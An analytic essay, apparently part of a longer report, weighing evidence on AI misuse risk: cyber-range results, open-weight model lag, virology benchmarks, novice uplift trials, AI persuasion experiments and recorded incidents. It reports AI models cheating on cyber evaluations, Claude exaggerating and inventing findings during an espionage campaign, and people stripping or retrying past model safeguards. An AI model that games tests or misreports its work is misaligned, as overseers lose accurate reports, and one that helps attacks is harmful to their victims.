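AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 12 out of 12. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in 11 out of 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. The difference between the July and September models is too large to be luck, but twelve successes don't prove perfect reliability, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would get twelve in a row about once in twenty tries.

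Some of the coverage made the feat sound faster than it usually was. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours, but that was GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A criminal gang could easily afford either. AISI was more surprised that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.

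The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. A standard Windows protection was also off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the testers had also misconfigured a router, which gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords. AISI plans to correct this and to test models from outside the network as well as from inside.

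Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could breach some British organisations on their own. Such a breach would not necessarily cause serious harm.

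### How well test scores carry over

Even a realistic range is a tidy problem. Somebody has chosen the goal, supplied working tools and made sure that success is easy to recognise. Some models also find ways to score without doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may reflect a flaw in the test more than skill at hacking. (A model that finds a way round its examiners is hardly reassuring, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face that month.)

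Tests on real products are a useful check. Irregular, a security company, has one called FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

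The improvement is large, but a large gap remains. GPT-6 Astra also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty don't reliably predict what will be difficult for a model.

There are equally good reasons to think that test scores are too low, and AISI calls its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better prompts or tools might have brought out more capability, which is known as the capability elicitation problem. Limits on computing can also lower scores. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) when it measures time horizons, so that it can compare old models with new ones. On The Last Ones it allowed 100 million, and the models were still improving when they reached that limit. Published scores also go out of date quickly, because a company may have a better model by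 the time anyone reads them.

Whether the test scores overstate or understate the danger depends on the target. The tests include no defenders, so the scores probably make the danger to an organisation with a good security team look closer than it is. They are more likely to be too low for an organisation with old software and no security team, where the absence of defenders is realistic.

### When open-weight models catch up

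The length of Toner's adaptation buffer depends on the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones such as the Astra models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that had a similar score and counted the months between their releases. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the longer cyber ranges. AISI regards the 7-month figure as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. The true lag may also be a little shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

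Open models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. Refusals had little effect on the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but AISI got past this by trying again a few times.

If the lag applies to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model should have matched its April performance between August and November 2026. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed The Last Ones even sooner. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July, it finished in 1 of 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the model's files.

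| Model | Released (2026) | Open-weight | Average steps out of 32 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | No | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April version) | April | No | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Yes | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | Yes | 17 | 1 of 10 |

One success in ten is weak evidence either way. A model with a true success rate of 30% would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The average number of steps is more informative, and by that measure Kimi K3 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. So the lag remained, and Kimi K3 had not caught up with Mythos Preview. It was further behind on other tests. The two institutes also asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome into working attacks. The best models achieved the most serious kind of attack on an average of 20 flaws, and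 Kimi K3 on none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 had no verified successes on FrontierCyber.

The prediction therefore came true early for a single completion, but these results do not show that any open model matched Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps by November. AISI published no newer test of hacking by open-weight models up to late October. In July, it had warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

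The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, gives January to April 2027. Haigh estimates that open-weight models will be able to solve something like Zero Energy during 2027, according to Diario TI. A hospital that needs three years to improve its security will not be ready in time on either estimate.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biological test, the Virology Capabilities Test, measures how well a model answers questions about laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with 57 expert virologists. It has 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images. Most concern experiments that have gone wrong, and the virologists drew many of them from problems in their own laboratories. The virologists tried to write questions that nobody could answer with a quick web search.

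To get a human comparison, the researchers gave experts questions from their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. They then ranked each model against the experts. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Share of experts it outscored |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 75% |
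| o1 | about 89% |
| o3 | about 95% |

These rankings come from April 2025, so every model in the table is now old. They show that at least some practical laboratory knowledge can be put into questions, and that models answer those questions better than most specialists do. This is evidence against the view that language models can't learn such knowledge because scientists never write it down.

However, if the questions are hard enough, a model can outrank nearly every expert and still give a lot of bad advice. Models also did less well relative to experts on other tests. On ProtocolQA, which covers common laboratory methods, o3 scored 78% and experts averaged 79%. On the harder BioLP-bench, o4-mini scored 34%, compared with 38% for experts.

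Answering a troubleshooting question is also a small part of the work. Before the question can be asked, someone has to design the experiment, obtain the materials, carry out most of the steps, notice that something is wrong and describe it in the right words. The test then offers a list of possible answers, which a novice in a laboratory would not have. The novice may not even notice the problem. A correct answer also doesn't provide a virus, equipment or manual skill.

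The AI Frontiers article, a guest commentary that calls for tighter restrictions, argues that the spread of virology skills to hundreds of millions of chatbot users raises the risk by orders of magnitude. The test does not support this claim, because a test of models alone cannot show that users gain those skills. The article accepts that no freely available model could create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise. Its more modest conclusion, that models can help people who already work with viruses overcome practical problems, is well supported.

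### Viruses with AI-written genomes

Some biological AI systems write genetic sequences instead of answering questions. The Stanford team described in the previous section used one to write whole genomes, and some of these produced working viruses. This is stronger evidence of a capability than a quiz score or MegaSyn's list of molecules that nobody made, because the team built and tested the designs.

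The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and scientists still had to make the DNA and test which designs worked. They can do that safely with bacteria in a dish. Somebody who wanted a virus that spreads between people would have no comparably quick and safe way to find the few designs that work, so the team's success rate of about 5% would be a much greater obstacle.

In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering training data, as the Stanford team did to exclude human viruses, works well as a safeguard in open-weight protein models but may not last if someone trains the model further. A skilled group with the right data might therefore undo the safeguard, which suggests, as Lentzos argues, that trained teams are the more immediate concern.

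### Developers' danger levels

AI companies define danger levels that call for stronger precautions, then use test results to decide whether a model has reached one. OpenAI's levels for cyber capabilities include High and the more serious Critical. It first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, and rated GPT-6 Astra Critical that September.

Both were OpenAI's judgements of its own products. A company may have reasons to overstate or understate a model's danger, since a frightening label advertises a powerful model but also brings costs and delays. There is outside evidence for the Critical rating. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI's results on Zero Energy support it. Irregular's tests confirm that GPT-6 Astra is a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but it failed every elite challenge, so the top level does not mean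 a model can break into anything. The February decision was precautionary, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's uncertainty than of what the model could do.

Anthropic has separate levels for known chemical and biological weapons and for novel ones. It found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached the level for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. This too is a company's judgement of its own model. The finding fits the evidence from biology, where helping with existing pathogens looks much nearer than inventing new ones.

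Outsiders will find such biological claims harder to check than cyber claims. AISI could build a company network and count how often a model took control of it, but nobody can lawfully test a model by having people make biological weapons with its help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of evaluations for High and Critical biological capability, and any such evaluation has to use a substitute for the harmful act. The most realistic substitute is to give people harmless laboratory work and measure how much further they get with a model than without one.

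## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources. Researchers recruit volunteers, decide at random who gets AI, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The random choice matters because people who like using AI may also be better informed or more persistent than people who don't. The comparison group usually has the internet, since anyone planning harm would have it too.

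Researchers can report the result as a ratio or as a difference:

relative uplift = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

absolute uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

As an invented example, suppose AI raises novices' chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, and a trained team's from 40% to 60%. The relative uplift is 4 for the novices and 1.5 for the team, but AI adds only 0.3 percentage points to the novices' chance, compared with 20 to the team's. A headline about people doing "four times better" with AI may therefore describe people who still nearly always fail.

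Misuse involves a person using the model, so an uplift trial gives more direct evidence about it than a capability test does. A model that outscores most virologists may be little help to someone who asks the wrong question, believes a wrong answer or contaminates the sample. A trial captures all of these failures. But trials are slow and expensive, and their results apply most directly to the people and models tested.

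Early trials tested only planning. In 2024 the think tank RAND asked 36 people, from novices to experts, to plan a biological attack, and found little difference between the plans of those who had a language model and those who had only the internet. OpenAI ran a similar study that year with 50 biologists and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now very old.

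### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial to include real laboratory work, which ran from June to August 2025. The research non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. It gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous conversations. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions.

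The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that cannot copy itself unaided. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Participants got a goal and a safety course, but had to find a method themselves, work out the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

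Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, and so did five without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
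| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI seems to have helped most with keeping cells alive. The difference between people with and without AI narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance when Hong and colleagues included all participants, but met it when they included only the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

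When the team divided the four later tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so many of the comparisons count the same people again.

### Too few successes to settle the question

The main result leaves open whether AI helped. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead, at 7.8%. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four. The team had planned for far more successes, and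 both groups did worse than forecasters had expected.

The team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, accounting for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

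I expect the right answer is modest help, but the team added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Its upper limit is the most useful part for questions of timing, because it suggests that the models of mid-2025 are very unlikely to improve the average novice's success at such tasks fivefold.

For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for the three tasks would suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of completing them all, but that calculation assumes that success at one task was unrelated to success at the others. If that were true, the rates in the table would lead us to expect one or two finishers in each group. There were four and five, evidently because a few capable people passed everything.

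This matters because a threat would come from the most capable novices, not the average one. The millions of chatbot users include many people as able as the nine who finished, but nine are too few to show whether AI helps such people more than it helps others.

The conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. Real attackers would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials and carry out the tasks in sequence. But they could also take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help, none of which the trial allowed.

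### Wrong advice from the models

Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

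Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, which helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out how much this mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA assembly task. Participants first have to choose pieces of DNA that fit together, which requires no manual skill.

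Of the 77 people with AI, 60 ordered materials for this task and 12 assembled the DNA correctly. Notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part of the work was 41%. The original analysis counted 56 people as having ordered the right materials, though many of them had also ordered wrong pieces. That count implies a success rate of only 21%, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

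This weakens the trial's apparent support for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of tacit knowledge. Some of what looked like clumsiness came from bad advice, which developers can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. The researchers think a new trial could find greater uplift.

As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 32% of the AI group would have completed the DNA task, instead of 16%. This is probably too high, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been worse in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how those people would have done. Only 18% of the group produced the virus, so even perfect advice on DNA could not have raised the share completing all three core tasks above 18%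 without better help on virus production too.

Newer models still have trouble with other laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met only about 41% of the scoring criteria. These criteria were based on what the laboratory had actually decided, so they may have penalised some reasonable alternatives.

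The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use. A trained biologist might well supply such a hint but a novice probably couldn't, which is one reason to expect the same model to help the biologist more.

### Novices at a screen

Trials of computer-based tasks gave much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard questions and problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with access to several mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Ten participants without a science background answered most of the written questions, switching between the two conditions from task to task. The other 47, who could program, usually did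 one longer task each.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. The effect is still large, and people with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts with the internet scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41% and experts 31%. On a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and novices with AI 25%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so their scores don't show how well they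 would do at their own work.

Novices would often have done better to copy the model's answer. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as novices using AI. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Novices trusted AI too little on these questions, but in the laboratory some trusted it when it was wrong. They have no good way to tell when a model is right, which limits how much they gain from one that is only sometimes right.

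The one set of tasks where AI brought no gain was a long virology problem. Everyone who attempted it received the scientific paper that described the central method. People without AI scored 58% and people with it 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed most of AI's advantage, which would mean that much of the advantage lies in finding the right information. They are cautious about this explanation because they had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models had refused to answer.

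Refusals were otherwise rarely a problem. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team also found it trivial and cheap to strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Trials that use unfiltered models are therefore a reasonable guide to what an attacker could obtain.

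### Why screens and laboratories give different results

The questions in biology tests are written in technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests therefore mostly measure a model's value to experts, who can describe their own problems that way. Novices may also leave some of a model's abilities unused. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work.

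Laboratory evidence is also messier than the evidence in most tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, points out that existing benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear pictures and conflicting observations.

Mistakes also accumulate over a project. Suppose a person who scores 28% on a test of separate questions takes on a project that needs five correct decisions in a row. If he makes each decision correctly 28% of the time, he will complete the project about once in 600 attempts. The true figure would be better, because laboratory decisions are often easier than these test questions and people can try again. But the calculation helps to explain how a large gain on a test can disappear in a laboratory.

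The same arithmetic is a reason not to rely on the 2025 result for long. By May 2026, the best models scored roughly 60% on the virology test, according to Hindustan Times. At that accuracy per decision, five correct decisions in a row would happen about 8% of the time. Accuracy per decision would have roughly doubled, while the chance of success at the whole project would have risen about 45-fold. If novices learned to follow the models' advice when it was right, and had the manual skill to carry it out, uplift in the laboratory could grow much faster than test scores.

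### Trained biologists

Anthropic tested people with more skill for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with the model in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates wrote a plan for a difficult virology task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect plan, those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37.

This is a substantial gain for people who already knew a lot, but none of the plans was fully viable. Plans made with Mythos Preview still had an average of 4.3 critical failures. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, so newer models do not always help more. In a separate trial about a catastrophic biological scenario, assessors found no plan that was likely to succeed and to which the model had contributed a lot.

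Anthropic ran these trials on its own product and decided what counted as a critical failure. The trials had only a few dozen participants, and nobody tested a plan in a laboratory. They are still the best evidence available on how much AI helps trained people, and they fit Lentzos's argument that AI amplifies expertise.

By June 2026, Anthropic believed its next model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" if it had no safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model was below its danger threshold for novel weapons, but with much less confidence than for earlier models.

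Novices using 2026 models have done far worse, at least at planning. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned the reconstruction of a virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Reflection, an AI company, published the report in November, when it was about to release Beam. Seventeen of the 20 novices scored zero.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial cannot show that because it had no group working with the internet alone. It can test whether Beam adds to the risk from a model that people can already download, though with ten people in each group it could have detected only a very large difference. The low scores do suggest that neither model brings a typical novice anywhere near a workable plan. One participant did much better than the rest, and Reflection treated that person's score as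 an outlier that made the comparison less reliable. That is sensible statistically, but that participant may be the most important one for judging the risk of misuse.

### The missing trial

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of trained people using 2026 models in a laboratory. The Active Site trial used novices and old models, while Anthropic's used experts and a newer model but involved no laboratory work. A trial combining trained people, 2026 models and a laboratory would be the most likely to show a large effect, because trained people can ask better questions, notice wrong answers and carry out good advice.

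A researcher who helped run the Active Site trial explains in METR (2026) why such work is slow. Experts are harder to recruit than novices. Success is harder to define when a team attempts something new than when it follows an established method, and research with dual-use potential needs closer supervision.

Time is a bigger obstacle to these trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading set of biology questions. But it occupied four people for more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models during the trial. Companies usually have at most a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check what the results of quicker tests mean.

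Active Site says it will repeat its trial and could extend the method to people such as doctoral students, and Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. From the 2025 baseline of 6.6%, that would mean more than one novice in five finished the core tasks with AI. A new trial of the same size would probably detect a rise that large.

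A result like that would still cover only some of the steps needed to cause serious harm, and Guerra says it is very hard to test the risk from beginning to end. But if trained people with 2026 models did no better than trained people with the internet, the argument that AI has brought a biological attack closer would be much weaker.

### Persuasion

Experimental results look quite different for persuasion, which needs no laboratory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports a series of experiments by AISI and the University of Oxford, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these conversations, participants discussed a British policy proposal by text with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement with it on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after.

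The human persuaders had every encouragement to do well. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

| Persuader | Average shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
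| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. AI seems to persuade by supplying more information than a person can type in the same time, so a slower or shorter medium would remove much of its advantage.

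The coaching is the part of the study most like an uplift trial. Debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by only about one percentage point, which could have been chance. Coaching by the AI therefore did little for people who were already very good, although the AI easily beat them when it did the persuading itself. In a laboratory, AI can so far mainly coach, because someone still has to do the work by hand, though automated laboratories could change that.

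The effect extended to behaviour in the final experiment, where AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Donations are stronger evidence of a practical effect than changes on a rating scale, and the result suggests that AI could help fraudsters as well as charities.

However, the people in these experiments had agreed to hold a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. A campaign or a fraudster first has to get a stranger to reply, and a shift in opinion may fade before an election. The experiments show that AI can persuade people, so the capability is close by any definition. Experiments with volunteers cannot measure how much harm will follow, because that depends on who uses the AI and how many people they reach.

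## Misuse and accidents recorded so far

Incident records are the most direct evidence of whether harm from AI has begun. They cover what attackers did with AI and what AI systems did when something went wrong, whereas trials show what volunteers can do with AI in a set time. But much of the incident evidence comes from the companies whose systems were involved, and they choose what to publish.

Records of misuse also lack a comparison group. A criminal who used AI might have committed the same crime without it, so for each case we have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

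### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

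People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack and deciding which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard security tools that anyone can download, and its own software mainly connected those tools to Claude.

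If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team could in principle handle five to ten times as much. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check everything. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported login details that didn't work. Anthropic regards such errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A well-funded state group would probably have spied on some of these organisations without AI, using the same tools and more staff. AI most likely added the ability to attack many targets at once, which corresponds to more attempts in the earlier worked example. We can't tell whether AI also raised the chance of success per attempt, because nobody has published the group's success rate before it used Claude.

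Outsiders had good reason to question the account. Security firms usually publish technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so that other organisations can look for the same intruders. Anthropic's 2025 report contains none, so nobody else could use it to check the attribution to China or the claim that AI did 80–90% of the work. The report also served Anthropic's interests in some ways, since it made Claude look powerful and recommended AI for defence. But a company gains little by inventing a story in which its own product breaks into government agencies. The break-ins probably happened, but the 80–90% figure is one company's estimate.

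### The same methods in criminal hands

The evidence from the following year is better. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). This time Anthropic published technical traces for several cases. In one of these cases, a Russian espionage operation aimed mainly at Ukraine and Europe used a theft method that Microsoft had described independently in July.

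Complaints about Anthropic's evidence continued. The National (2026) quotes an X user who objected to "more stuff that cannot be verified". That criticism is too harsh for the cyber cases but reasonable for the biological ones.

The cyber cases suggest that the approach spread quickly. Anthropic described it in a suspected state operation in 2025. By August 2026 the company had found criminals and a lone activist using much the same approach against many victims. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another break-in, the attackers went from one stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

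ShinyHunters was already notorious for large thefts, so its affiliates would presumably have kept stealing without AI. But Anthropic thinks campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If so, AI has let some small groups do what only large ones could do before, which is a bigger change than making a large group somewhat faster.

These attackers were not using the strongest models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos, the model that completed AISI's simulated network attack in April, or on Fable, a newer and more heavily safeguarded model. The recorded misuse is therefore well short of what the strongest models can do in tests. Misuse of other companies' models, which Anthropic cannot see, may also be more advanced.

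### Five requests about pathogens and toxins

The same report describes five cases in which scientists asked Claude for help with research on pathogens or toxins. The scientists were all in places where Anthropic does not offer its service, and they reached Claude through channels that hid their locations.

| Subject of the research | Claude's contribution | Effect of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
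| Altering chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, in ways that could make it more dangerous | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped to plan experiments and analyse data over several weeks | Limited the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, because the project aimed to weaken the virus |
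| Animal venoms, as a source of painkillers and other drugs | Helped to build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the design work and progress reports | Allowed most of it |

Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, so it is unclear whether any of this was misuse. Its suspicions rest on details such as the plan for a military institute to carry out the chikungunya work, and a researcher's instruction to keep descriptions of toxins vague in official reports. Hiding one's location is weak evidence of bad intent, because anyone in an excluded country has to do it to use Claude for any purpose. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers hostile and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

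All five scientists could probably have continued without AI. The bird flu researcher appeared to have access to samples of the virus, and Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. Claude contributed more to the grant application on smallpox-like viruses, supplying the central hypothesis, the design of the experiments and the statistical plan. But it saved time only on desk work, and the laboratory work would take as long as before. People could do demanding work of this kind long before language models existed. The War on the Rocks article recounts how its author produced live poliovirus in a laboratory almost twenty years ago, as a 19-year-old intern.

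The cases show that trained people in state-supported programmes want the best American models and will go to some trouble to get them, though Anthropic does not present the cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". After Anthropic closed the accounts in the chikungunya case, the platform's operator returned within days. The operator also arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude refused. This supports Lentzos's view that trained teams are the group to watch, but Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so other kinds of user may be missing.

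Outsiders can't check whether the concern is justified and have to rely on Anthropic's judgement, because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries and most of the technical details. Withholding them was a sensible precaution, taken partly because identifying the scientists could expose innocent people to harm.

Enikos reports that in 2025 Indian authorities accused a doctor and several others of planning bioterrorism, and said the group had asked chatbots about making the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even a successful attack could not have caused a pandemic.

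The most direct help with weapons described in Anthropic's report involved conventional ones. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The group already had the hardware and relevant expertise, but without Claude it would have had to find software engineers. None of the recorded biological cases shows a comparable move from using AI to producing a physical weapon.

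### Fraud

Fraud needs no laboratory or rare materials, so we would expect AI to affect it early. Reported cybercrime losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to FBI figures cited in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that fraud made up 85% of the 2025 total, or $17.7 billion.

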